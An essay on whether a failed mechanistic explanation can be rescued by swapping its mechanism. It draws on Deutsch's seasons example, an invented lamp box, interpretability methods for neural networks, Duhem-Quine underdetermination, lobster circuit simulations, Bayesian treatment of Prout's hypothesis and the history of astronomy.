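# Can a failed mechanistic explanation be saved by swapping its mechanism?

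## What does it mean to save an explanation by swapping its mechanism?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it and how those parts interact. For example, climate scientists explain the warmth of the Earth's surface by describing gases that let sunlight in and absorb outgoing infrared radiation. Researchers look for the same kind of explanation when they ask what inside an artificial neural network produces its answers. If a prediction from such an explanation fails, a defender can keep the claim about what happens and change the parts or interactions said to produce it. Whether this saves the explanation is an old question in the philosophy of science, and it has come up again in the study of neural networks.

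David Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, uses a Greek myth about winter to illustrate the problem. Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth and agriculture, negotiates her release on condition that Persephone marries Hades and eats a magic seed that compels her to visit him once a year. Whenever Persephone is away, Demeter grieves and commands the world to turn cold, and nothing grows. The story is false, but it does explain winter in the sense that it names agents and derives a cold season from their actions. The contract and the seed explain why the cold returns every year.

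The story is also testable. If Demeter's grief chills the world, winter has to come everywhere at once. But Australia is warm when Greece is cold, and a Greek who had known this could have concluded that something in the myth was wrong. Deutsch focuses on how that Greek could then have repaired the myth with one new sentence, in which Demeter banishes warmth from her surroundings and it has to go to the southern hemisphere. This version predicts a northern winter and a southern summer, just as travellers would report.

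He could have changed much more. Deutsch makes up a version in which Persephone escapes and returns each spring to take revenge on Hades by filling his caverns with cool spring air. The hot air she displaces rises and causes summer. In Norse mythology, the god Freyr fights an endless war against cold and darkness, and the Earth is warm when he is winning. Freyr's war fits the randomness of weather slightly better than the marriage contract does, but it fits the regularity of the seasons worse. In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, Deutsch says this freedom exists because the details of the Persephone myth are connected to the seasons only through the myth itself.

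In the accepted explanation of the seasons, by contrast, the Earth's axis is tilted relative to the plane of its orbit and keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the sun. Each hemisphere therefore tilts towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. The sun's rays strike the ground more steeply in the hemisphere tilted towards it, so each square metre there receives more heat. Replacing the sun with the moon ruins the explanation, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. Physicists can check, without observing the seasons, that a surface tilted away from a source of heat warms less and that a spinning sphere's axis keeps its direction. Astronomers first proposed the tilt to explain why the sun's height in the sky changes over the year, and it also implies, with no further assumptions, that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons.

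Deutsch argues that if travellers had found the same seasons at the same time all over the planet, defenders of the tilt could not have saved their explanation, since no easy change would make a tilted axis cool both hemispheres at once. He calls such an explanation "hard to vary" because its details can't be changed without spoiling it. He is perhaps a little quick here, since a stubborn defender could still have doubted the travellers' calendars. But that defender would be changing an assumption other than the tilt, which matters a great deal when judging whether the mechanism has been swapped.

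### Effects, mechanisms and predictions

In the Persephone story, winter comes to Greece once a year because Demeter grieves. Australia has summer during the Greek winter. This is consistent with the claim that Greece has a yearly winter, which implies nothing about Australia. But it counts against the claim that Demeter's grief is the cause, because in her grief she commands the whole world to be cold, so Australia should have winter at the same time.

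An effect is the observed behaviour that someone proposes a mechanism to explain. Philosophers more often call it a "phenomenon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Many philosophers have adopted this definition. An earlier, much-cited definition in *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) required the changes a mechanism produces to be regular. The minimal definition drops that requirement, so a mechanism that works only once still counts.

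On this view, a mechanism is always a mechanism of some effect, and the effect determines which parts belong to it. Anyone who replaces the mechanism therefore has to be clear about what stays the same. After the news from Australia, the effect to be explained has grown from "cold here every year" to "cold here while it is warm in Australia", and a replacement mechanism has to account for the larger effect.

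A prediction is a statement, derived from an explanation, about what someone will observe under given conditions. An observation that contradicts the prediction refutes the explanation or, more strictly, the combination of the explanation and any other assumptions used in the derivation.

In an invented example, a sealed box has a button, a lamp and two dials, each numbered 0 to 9. Somebody tries all 100 settings and finds that pressing the button lights the lamp exactly when the two digits add up to an even number. This is the effect to be explained. An engineer proposes a mechanism in which the button starts a motor, the motor turns a shaft one notch for each unit of the sum, and a contact closes to light the lamp if the shaft stops at an even notch. Eighteen notches should take longer than two, so she predicts that the lamp will light later for 9 and 9 than for 1 and 1. She times both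 settings, and the delay is the same.

### Three responses to a failed prediction

She may decide that the shaft is fine and one of her other assumptions is wrong. Her prediction assumed that the motor ran at a steady speed and that the stopwatch was precise enough to show the difference. The extra assumptions needed to derive a prediction from a theory are called auxiliary hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis has observable consequences only when combined with others, including beliefs about how instruments work, so when a prediction fails, one of those other hypotheses may be at fault. If the engineer now supposes that the motor speeds up for longer turns, she has changed an auxiliary hypothesis and kept her mechanism.

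Or she can discard the shaft and suppose that each dial works a switch, which goes up for an odd digit and down for an even one, and that the lamp lights when both switches are in the same position. Two digits have an even sum when both are odd or both are even, and an odd sum otherwise. The new mechanism therefore gives the right answer on all 100 settings, as the old one did, but no part of it has to travel further for 9 and 9. This is a mechanism swap, in which the claim about the effect stays the same but a different mechanism produces the effect. The Greek who says Demeter sends the warmth south makes a smaller swap, keeping Demeter and her grief and changing only what she does to the weather.

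The border between these two responses is not perfectly sharp. Whether the motor's speed is a background assumption or part of the mechanism depends on what the engineer originally proposed as her mechanism. If she described a box with a steady motor in it, a motor that speeds up is a revised mechanism, and she can't claim to have changed only a background assumption.

The remaining response is to retreat to a weaker claim. The engineer can say only that the lamp lights on even sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Carl Craver and David Kaplan, calls this kind of description a phenomenal model. It describes what goes into a mechanism, what modulates it and what comes out, but not the relevant causal structure inside. Such a model can be true and useful, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what will happen when a wire breaks. This retreat is always available, and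 some philosophers recommend stopping there on principle. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, mentions Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which advises believing only a theory's observable consequences.

Deutsch gives an example of a retreat that claims more than it seems to. He imagines an ancient astronomer who has thought of the tilt theory but dislikes what it implies about unvisited southern lands. The astronomer amends the theory to say that seasons come when the tilt predicts in the known world, and on those same dates everywhere else. This agrees with everything he has observed. But a tilted axis could not produce seasons on the same dates everywhere, so he can no longer hold that the tilt causes the seasons anywhere, even on his home island. He is left with a rule of thumb that makes a definite but false prediction about the south. The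 engineer who claims only what she found on the 100 settings she tried has also given up her mechanism, but she has not added a guess about settings she never tried.

### Swaps after a failure, and rivals that fitted all along

The engineer turned to the switches because the timing contradicted the shaft explanation. Suppose instead that a colleague had proposed the switches on the first day, before anyone had thought to measure the timing. Both explanations would have fitted all 100 settings, so there would have been too little evidence to choose between them. No prediction would have failed, so there would have been no failed explanation to save.

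The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as different forms of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. In the holist form, a prediction has failed and the evidence leaves open what to revise. In the contrastive form, the evidence that supports one theory supports others equally well, whether or not a prediction has failed. The Persephone and Freyr myths are contrastive rivals. Both explain winter, and the Australian summer refutes both, so switching from Persephone to Freyr would not have saved the Greek explanation. The claim that Demeter sends warmth south belongs to the holist form because it responds to the failed prediction.

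Fitting the known effect shows only that a mechanism could produce it. The literature on mechanisms distinguishes a "how-possibly" account, of how parts might be organised to produce the effect, from a "how-actually-enough" account, which describes how they are in fact organised, as accurately as the purpose requires. Before the timing, shaft and switches were both how-possibly accounts of the box. Measuring the delay with a stopwatch could test them because they gave conflicting predictions about it, and Deutsch regards such a conflict between viable theories as the essence of an experimental test. An engineer who thinks of the switches only after the timing is in a weaker position, because she designed her account to fit the equal delays she already knew about.

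### The same terms inside a neural network

Now suppose the box contains a small neural network that has learned the task from examples. A neural network is a long calculation carried out by many simple, connected units. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. A component is any part of the network that a researcher picks out, such as one unit, a group of units or a whole layer. Unlike the engineer, the researcher can open the box and read every weight and activation, but the numbers aren't labeled, so most of her work is finding out what they represent.

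The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide its explanations into two parts, the algorithm the network carries out and where in the network that algorithm is located. For the box, the shaft corresponds to the algorithm "add the digits, then check whether the total is even", and the switches correspond to "check whether each digit is odd, then compare". A researcher might locate either algorithm in one set of components or in another.

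The "where" is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that the researcher claims produces the behaviour. She can test it by running it alone and counting how often its answer differs from the full network's. Méloux and colleagues call that fraction the circuit error; a circuit whose answers match the network's on 97 of the 100 settings has an error of 0.03. To describe the "what", researchers need features and an alignment map. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents, such as "the first digit is odd". Because a feature may not be represented by any single unit, researchers often look for it as a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of several units. An alignment map is the rule for which activations stand for which values in the algorithm. For a single unit, it could be as simple as "below 0.5 means even, above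 0.5 means odd".

Researchers also interfere with activations as well as reading them. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. Suppose a researcher sets a unit *c* in the box's network to zero. If *c* held the total of the two digits, the rest of the network now works with a total of 0 every time, so the lamp always lights and is wrong on the 50 settings with an odd sum. If *c* instead held whether the first digit is odd, with 0 for even, the network treats every first digit as even, and the lamp is wrong on the 50 settings where that digit is odd. Both cases produce 50 errors, so a researcher who looked only at that number would learn that *c* matters but not what it holds. She could learn what it holds from a list of the settings that went wrong.

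An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, and the researcher checks whether the output changes as her explanation predicts. She runs the network on 3 and 4 and records the activation of *c*. Then she runs it on 2 and 1, which normally leaves the lamp dark, but sets *c* to the recorded activation. If *c* holds the total, this replaces a 3 with a 7, and the lamp stays dark because both are odd. If *c* holds whether the first digit is odd, this replaces "even" with "odd", which matches the odd second digit, so the lamp lights.

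Suppose she had claimed that the network adds the digits and stores the total in *c*, and the lamp lights. She can now change either part of her mechanism. She can keep *c* and give it a role in the other algorithm, or keep the addition and look for the total in other components. Méloux and colleagues count either change as a move to an incompatible explanation, since each puts a different causal path between input and output. She can also retreat to the claim that *c* makes a difference to the lamp, but that claim gives her only a location in the network, without an algorithm.

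## Is there always another mechanism that fits the observations?

When the delays came out equal, the engineer could blame the shaft or she could blame her assumptions about the motor and the stopwatch. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science who worked around 1900, argued that no experiment can make this choice. Let T be the theory under test, A the auxiliary hypotheses taken together, and O the observation that they jointly predict. With an arrow for "implies", his argument is:

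(T and A) → O

not O

therefore, not (T and A)

The last line is true if T is false, A is false, or both are. For the box, T is the shaft, A covers the motor and the stopwatch, and O is the longer delay for 9 and 9. The engineer has to be confident of A to conclude that there is no shaft.

Duhem's own example is the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light is a stream of particles or a wave in a medium. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds, and physicists took his result to show that light travels faster in air. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Duhem pointed out that the particle theorists' prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. He thought physicists who tried would "undoubtedly have succeeded" in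 building a particle optics that agreed with Foucault's result. He added that even if Foucault had conclusively refuted the particle theory, that would not have proved that light is a wave, because it might be something nobody had yet imagined.

### Quine's stronger claim and Grünbaum's reply

Duhem was writing about physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. He described a person's beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges, so a conflict with experience can be resolved by changing any of many beliefs. If I believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street and then see none, I can give up that belief, or I can decide that I am on another street or hallucinating. Quine concluded that a person can hold on to any statement "come what may" by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs.

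This goes further than Duhem's argument does. Write O′ for what the observer actually saw. Duhem showed that A may be the false part. Quine's claim, at least on a strong reading, is that for any T and any O′ there is a replacement A′ such that

(T and A′) → O′

In 1960 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that logic doesn't guarantee there is always another mechanism that fits the observations. In an essay on Duhem's thesis, Ariew quotes him as saying that nobody can promise in advance a "non-trivial version" of the auxiliary assumptions from which the observation follows.

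The word "non-trivial" matters because A′ could always be the trivial statement "if T, then O′", which together with T implies O′ for any T and O′. The engineer could assume that if the box contains a shaft, then the delays are equal. Her shaft hypothesis would then fit the stopwatch readings, but it wouldn't explain why eighteen notches take no longer than two. To explain that with a shaft, she needs something like a motor that speeds up by just the right amount, and whether the box contains one is an empirical question.

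Ariew thinks that Grünbaum's target is closer to Quine's thesis than to Duhem's. That seems right, although the same objection applies to Duhem's confidence that particle optics could be repaired, since he had not produced the repair.

Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, challenged Quine's claim in 1990 by asking what "can" means in it. People are psychologically able to cling to any belief, but it doesn't follow that they can do so reasonably, and Laudan held that nobody had given a good argument that they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is a little too quick as a reply to Quine, who considered the rules of good reasoning part of the web of belief and open to revision like everything else. That is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to justify those rules from scratch. But an engineer choosing between a shaft and a pair of switches already accepts the rules,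 so Laudan's distinction is enough for her.

### What a swap leaves standing

Duhem and Quine were discussing someone who keeps T and changes A. In a mechanism swap, the engineer keeps A and changes T. Let E be the claim about the effect, that the lamp lights exactly when the two digits have an even sum, and let M₁ be the shaft. Before the timing she had:

(M₁ and A) → E

(M₁ and A) → O

The stopwatch then gave her "not O". If she trusts her auxiliaries, she must conclude "not M₁". So she proposes the switches, M₂, which also imply E but not the longer delay.

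Finding another mechanism doesn't save M₁. She looked for one because she had concluded "not M₁", and that conclusion still stands. If she later learns that the stopwatch was faulty, the shaft becomes a possible explanation again, but that would be because A had changed, not because of the switches.

Apart from E itself, she keeps only the claim, S, that some mechanism produces E. S amounts to "M₁ or M₂ or M₃ ...", with every mechanism that could produce E on the list. Since each of these implies S, S is at least as probable as any of them. But S rules out only what every mechanism on the list rules out.

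The delay shows how little that can be. The shaft implies a longer delay for 9 and 9 than for 1 and 1, and the switches imply equal delays. In a third possible mechanism, M₃, the shaft turns one notch for each unit by which the sum falls short of 18. Because 18 is even, the shaft stops at an even notch exactly when the sum is even, so M₃ also implies E. But this shaft doesn't turn at all for 9 and 9, so the lamp should light sooner than for 1 and 1. The original shaft ruled out two of the three possible results, including the one measured. S rules out none of them, so no timing could have counted against it.

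S has some content. If the lamp started to light for 3 and 4, that would count against S, because E would be false and the mechanism would have nothing to produce. But this risk of being wrong comes from E, the claim about the effect, and S adds almost nothing to it.

Similarly, only some evidence for the shaft would also support the switches. The 100 settings supported the shaft only because the shaft implies E, so they support the switches just as directly. If the engineer had also heard a motor humming inside the box, that would have supported the shaft but not the switches. M₂ needs evidence of its own, and the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos wrote rules for what such a replacement should have to predict.

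### Do serious rivals always exist?

The more mechanisms that could fit the observations, the safer S is from refutation. If the shaft and the switches were the only two mechanisms that could light the lamp on even sums, then refuting one would establish the other, and refuting both would refute S. Philosophers disagree about how many rival mechanisms there are.

One argument that there is always another mechanism is that infinitely many curves fit any finite set of points on a graph, however many points are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia cautions against relying much on this argument, since scientists testing a fundamental hypothesis are rarely just fitting a curve to points. Keeping only a theory's observable consequences doesn't produce a rival either, Stanford argues, because the result gives no second account of the hidden workings of nature.

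Bas van Fraassen offered a better example in 1980. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space. His laws of motion and gravity make the same predictions if the whole universe is drifting through space at a constant speed, in any direction. Each speed and direction gives a different theory, and no observation could tell us which is true. Van Fraassen calls such theories empirically equivalent.

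Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that two theories that are empirically equivalent today may not be equivalent later. On the traditional definition, set out in University of Pittsburgh's *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), theories are empirically equivalent if they have the same empirical consequences, so one must identify those consequences before calling two theories equivalent. But Duhem had shown that theories have such consequences only with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, and scientists revise their auxiliaries. They also build new instruments, which let them observe more. The shaft and the switches were equivalent for anyone who could see only the lamp, until someone brought a stopwatch. Even the equivalence in Newton's case could be lost. If a physicist assumes that light moves at a fixed speed through a medium at rest in absolute space, measurements of light could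 reveal a drift of the whole universe through that medium.

The reply does not show that observations could distinguish every pair of rivals. The physicist could instead suppose that the medium drifts along with everything else, which would make the theories equivalent again. Potter (1996) argues in *Underdetermination undeterred* that Laudan and Leplin miss the fundamental version of the thesis and fail to defeat even the version they discuss. But van Fraassen's example has a more basic limitation when applied to mechanisms. In all of his Newtonian theories the same bodies attract one another by the same law, so switching from a universe at rest to a drifting one does not replace the mechanism that keeps the planets in their orbits.

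Kyle Stanford's worry about rival theories applies even if later evidence could tell them apart. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, credits him with reviving in 2001 the problem of unconceived alternatives, which Lawrence Sklar had raised in 1975. Stanford argues from the historical record that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, when their evidence would also have supported a quite different theory that nobody had yet thought of. That theory later replaced the one they had chosen. He sees little reason to think that scientists today are in a better position. John Stuart Mill had already suspected in the nineteenth century that there are "probably a thousand more" hypotheses that would fit the phenomena but that human minds are not equipped to conceive.

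I find this the more serious problem for someone choosing a mechanism. An engineer who had thought only of the shaft and the switches might take the failure of the shaft as proof of the switches, even though the countdown shaft was also possible. The countdown shaft fails the timing test too, but she had no good reason to assume that every mechanism she had overlooked would fail it. Nobody can list the mechanisms nobody has thought of, so in most fields it is hard to say how many there are, but researchers have tried to count them in one small animal circuit.

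### Half a million circuits with the same rhythm

Lobsters have a small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives rhythmic movements of the foregut. In one of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm, three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order: a pacemaker group, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. The neurons are connected by synapses, which in this circuit inhibit the receiving cell. LP and PY fire when they rebound from the pacemaker's inhibition.

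Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of these neurons and synapses to get the rhythm. They built a simplified model with one neuron for each type and seven synapses. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which combine in 150 ways. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from absent to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron almost fixed while the signal lasts, which allows 135,000 combinations. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

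In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20 per cent, the neurons fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then applied a stricter test. Using recordings from 99 lobsters, they measured fifteen features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. A circuit passed if every feature lay within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average for that feature. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the original total.

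The survivors differed widely. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from absent to the maximum. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits whose firing patterns look almost the same, although every conductance (a measure of how easily current flows) they plot for the pair differs at least threefold. Tightening the test further did not reduce this variety much. They picked one circuit with a medium-length cycle and found 633 that came within 10 per cent of it on all fifteen features. Most of the synapses in that group still varied over the full range.

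The exception was the synapse from LP to PY. Its conductance exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits and never exceeded 30, although the simulations tested values up to 100. Earlier experiments had found that this synapse is weak in the living animal. So the rhythm did constrain the mechanism, because it excluded almost 98 per cent of the candidates and nearly determined the strength of one connection, but it left the others open.

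Whether these count as half a million rival mechanisms depends on how much detail a description of a mechanism includes. All the circuits come from one wiring diagram, and if the description says only that a pacemaker inhibits two followers, which rebound at different times, many of them could count as the same mechanism with different settings. But a synapse of strength zero is a missing connection, and predicting the effect of blocking that synapse with surgery or a drug requires knowing whether it was there.

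The simulations also can't show which circuits real lobsters have, so in the terms of the last section they are how-possibly accounts. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether animals really build their circuits from such varied parts. There could also be evidence beyond the fifteen features. The same animal produces other rhythms when chemicals called neuromodulators act on the circuit, and Prinz and colleagues note that requiring the models to reproduce those rhythms too might reduce the number of survivors. A later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, measured how well each of 100 differently built circuits with similar output withstood changes to its parameters. If two circuits with the same rhythm fail at different points, researchers can tell them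 apart.

### Dividing the blame

So far, a failed prediction has left only a yes-or-no choice between T and A. Scientists usually trust one more than the other, and Bayesian philosophers think this solves much of Duhem's problem. They treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule. They multiply the prior probability of each possibility by how probable the observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

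Colin Howson and Peter Urbach (1989) applied this to a hypothesis of the English chemist William Prout, who in 1815 suggested that hydrogen is the building block of the other elements. If so, their atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine should have weighed 36, but chemists measured 35.83. This measurement conflicts with Prout's hypothesis only under the auxiliary assumption that it was accurate. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter, Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis a prior of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6.

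If the two are independent, the prior for both being true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the priors in the other rows below are calculated the same way. We also need the probability of measuring 35.83 in each case. Only the ratios matter, and 0:2:1:1 reproduces the published results. One argument for the 2 is that careless weighings of a true 36 will tend to land near 36, whereas if Prout was wrong the weight could have been anything.

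| Prout's hypothesis | Measurements | Prior | Relative chance of 35.83 | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | accurate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | inaccurate | 0.36 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.878 |
| false | accurate | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.073 |
| false | inaccurate | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.049 |

The failed prediction lowers the probability of Prout's hypothesis only from 0.9 to 0.878, but it lowers the probability that the measurements are accurate from 0.6 to 0.073. It rules out the first row, where both are true, so each can now be true only if the other is false. The drops differ because, in the prior column, the case where only Prout's hypothesis is true has probability 0.36, while the case where only the measurements are accurate has 0.06. If Prout's hypothesis starts at 0.7 instead, the results are 0.65 and 0.21, so the theory is still much more probable.

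Prout was nevertheless wrong. Linda Hall Library's *William Prout* (2019) gives the modern atomic weight of chlorine as 35.45, which is not close to a whole multiple. The old measurement was also inaccurate, so the bottom row was the true one, although the calculation gives it a probability of about 5 per cent. The arithmetic is still correct, since improbable things are sometimes true. But the calculation can establish only how someone with those beliefs should have reacted to the measurement.

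Mayo's (1996) main objection, in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, is that the Bayesian answer to Duhem's question of which hypothesis is at fault only moves the question to the choice of priors. Her target is the philosopher Jon Dorling, who had worked out a similar case in which Newton's theory failed to predict the moon's acceleration and the blame fell on an assumption about the tides. She points out that exchanging the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary assumption puts the blame on Newton's theory. Prout's hypothesis can be blamed in the same way. A sceptical chemist who gave it a probability of 0.2 and the measurements 0.9 would end, with the same ratios, at about 0.05 and 0.86. *The Duhem Problem* reports that chemists on the Continent were in fact always sceptical. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, maintains that probability theory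 puts rational constraints on how scientists should change their beliefs. It does, but two chemists who both obey those constraints can still disagree about whether to blame the hypothesis or the measurements.

The result also depends on there being no good rival. Dorling said that a scientist may disregard an anomaly only if no plausible rival theory readily explains it. Suppose someone had proposed another theory of the elements that made a reading of 35.83 likely, so that the third row's relative chance was 20 instead of 1. With the same measurement and priors, the probability of Prout's hypothesis would have fallen from 0.9 to about 0.37, and the probability that the measurements were accurate would have stayed near 0.6. The table can't include an alternative that nobody has thought of, so a theory may keep its high probability partly because its defenders haven't thought of one.

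Mayo would rather test the auxiliary than assign it a number. On her account, an anomaly counts against a theory only if the evidence rules out an error in the auxiliaries. For that, they must have passed a severe test, one they would probably have failed if they were false. A scientist who blames the auxiliary also needs positive evidence that it is wrong. Without either kind of evidence, nobody yet knows where the error is. The chemists could have purified their chlorine again and weighed it by another method. The engineer can check her stopwatch against a second clock. But the motor, if there is one, is inside a sealed box, and as long as she can't test its speed separately, her case against the shaft depends on an untested assumption about the motor.

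## How were failed mechanisms rescued in astronomy, chemistry and physics?

Many scientists have been in the imaginary engineer's position, with a failed prediction and a mechanism they wanted to keep. Astronomers faced this with the Moon and later with Mercury, chemists with burnt metals, and physicists with the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Their repairs usually fitted the observation that had caused the problem, as they were designed to, but most later failed against other kinds of observations.

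### Epicycles and eccentrics

Greek astronomers tried to explain the motions of the sky by steady movement in circles. The Sun was an early difficulty. In the second century BC, Hipparchus measured 94½ days for spring and 92½ for summer, so the Sun does not appear to circle the Earth at a steady speed.

Astronomers had two devices to account for the Sun's apparent changes in speed. In one, the Sun moves steadily round an eccentric, a circle whose centre is some way from the Earth, so it seems slower on the far side. In the other, the Sun moves steadily round a small circle called an epicycle, whose centre moves steadily round a larger circle, the deferent, centred on the Earth.

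These look like different machines, but they can produce exactly the same path. Put the Earth at the origin. Let R be the radius of the large circle in either device, θ the angle through which it has turned, and e both the distance from the Earth to the eccentric's centre and the radius of the epicycle. The Sun's position is then:

eccentric: (e, 0) + (R cos θ, R sin θ)

epicycle: (R cos θ, R sin θ) + (e, 0)

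In the first line, (e, 0) is the fixed centre of the eccentric, and the Sun is a distance R from it. In the second, the epicycle's centre has moved through the angle θ, and the Sun is a distance e from that centre. The Sun goes round the epicycle at the same rate as the deferent turns but in the opposite direction, so it always lies in the same direction from the epicycle's centre. Both lines add the same two displacements in a different order, so the two devices give the Sun the same direction and distance at every moment. Nobody could tell from a record of its positions which device was moving it.

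In *Almagest*, the treatise he wrote in Alexandria around AD 150, Ptolemy proved geometrically that the eccentric and the epicycle are equivalent, then checked the result with numbers, taking e to be 1/24 of R. When the Sun has moved 30 degrees from its farthest point, both devices put it 1°9′ behind where steady motion round the Earth would have taken it. Observations favoured neither device, and Ptolemy chose the eccentric for the Sun because it needs one movement and the epicycle needs two. Hipparchus is said to have preferred the epicycle because it was his own idea, although *From Aristarchus to Diophantus*, a history of Greek mathematics, points out that the earlier mathematician Apollonius already understood it.

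Ptolemy rescued a failed model of the Moon by changing part of its mechanism. In Hipparchus's original model, the Moon moved on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle, the deferent. Hipparchus had fitted this model to eclipses, which happen only at new and full moon. According to *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, a history of mathematical astronomy, Ptolemy observed the Moon at other times some 300 years later and found that the model was wrong, most of all at half moon. He replaced the fixed deferent with one whose centre circles the Earth. This brings the epicycle closer to the Earth at half moon, so it looks larger and the Moon strays further from its average position. The change left the predictions for new and full moon as they were and gave good positions at half moon.

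But the new model also made the Moon's greatest distance about 1.9 times its least, so the Moon should look almost twice as wide when it is nearest. The real change is about 14 per cent. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, explained that the problem was general, because astronomers had chosen the sizes of the circles to fit the apparent motions. The real motions were quite different, so there was no reason for the distances to come out right.

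Anyone could have made this test by looking at the sky. In a later work, Ptolemy assumed that the model's circles physically exist, and he used the Moon's supposed range of distances as the first step in working out the size of the universe. This is evidence against the view that he thought of the model only as a device for calculating positions, which would make it a phenomenal model.

Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which astronomers of the later Middle Ages used to predict planetary positions. He found plain Ptolemaic theory, with a single epicycle each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn and almost all of Ptolemy's original numbers. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries. These agreed closely with the positions published by Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of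 the early sixteenth century, who would surely have used a better version of the theory if there had been one. Gingerich's results contradict popular histories in which later astronomers kept adding epicycles whenever a planet strayed from its predicted position, until the system was close to collapse. One edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* put the number at forty to sixty per planet by the thirteenth century.

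Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre in 1543, didn't reduce the number of circles. Gingerich counts 18 in his system and 15 in Ptolemy's, including only those needed for motion along the zodiac. Copernicus's predictions were not clearly better, and for Mars both systems could be wrong by about 5 degrees. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* describes a comparison by the Danish observer Tycho Brahe in which the Ptolemaic tables did better for Venus and Saturn and the Copernican ones for Mars and Jupiter. Griffiths's *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* examines a separate, disputed claim by the historian Thomas Kuhn that astronomy was in crisis before Copernicus.

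Ptolemy's arrangement was refuted by the appearance of Venus rather than by predictions of planets' positions. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does. Ptolemy had placed Venus between the Earth and the Sun, where it could never have looked much more than half lit. Tycho's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, was consistent with the full set of phases.

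### Neptune, Vulcan and the orbit of Mercury

By the 1840s Uranus was off the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. In Duhem's terms, he blamed A rather than T. He calculated where the planet would have to be, and in 1846 he sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune the night he received the letter, within one degree of the predicted place.

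Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position much more accurately than its orbit. He calculated that the planet was about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but it is 30 times as far. So the discovery confirmed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus from roughly the direction he had predicted, but it did not confirm his whole calculation.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The perihelion, the point of its elliptical orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier found that the actual movement was 38 arcseconds per century larger, a figure the American astronomer Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. Le Verrier considered assuming that Venus was heavier by a tenth or more, but then the calculations of the Earth's motion would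 no longer have matched observations. An unseen planet had explained the motion of Uranus, so he proposed that another planet, or a group of small bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit.

A planet inside Mercury's orbit should sometimes cross the face of the Sun as a dark spot and be visible beside the Sun during a total eclipse. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, soon reported seeing such a spot. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and named the planet Vulcan, although by his own estimate it was much too light to produce the whole unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers watched for it on the dates he predicted and saw nothing. During an eclipse in 1878, two experienced American observers reported unknown objects near the Sun, but their positions didn't agree, and critics thought they had seen ordinary stars. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Lick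 Observatory photographed the region at three eclipses and found no body large enough to explain the shift.

Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to reconcile the orbits of known planets with Newton's law of gravitation. He could not have known from this reasoning that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

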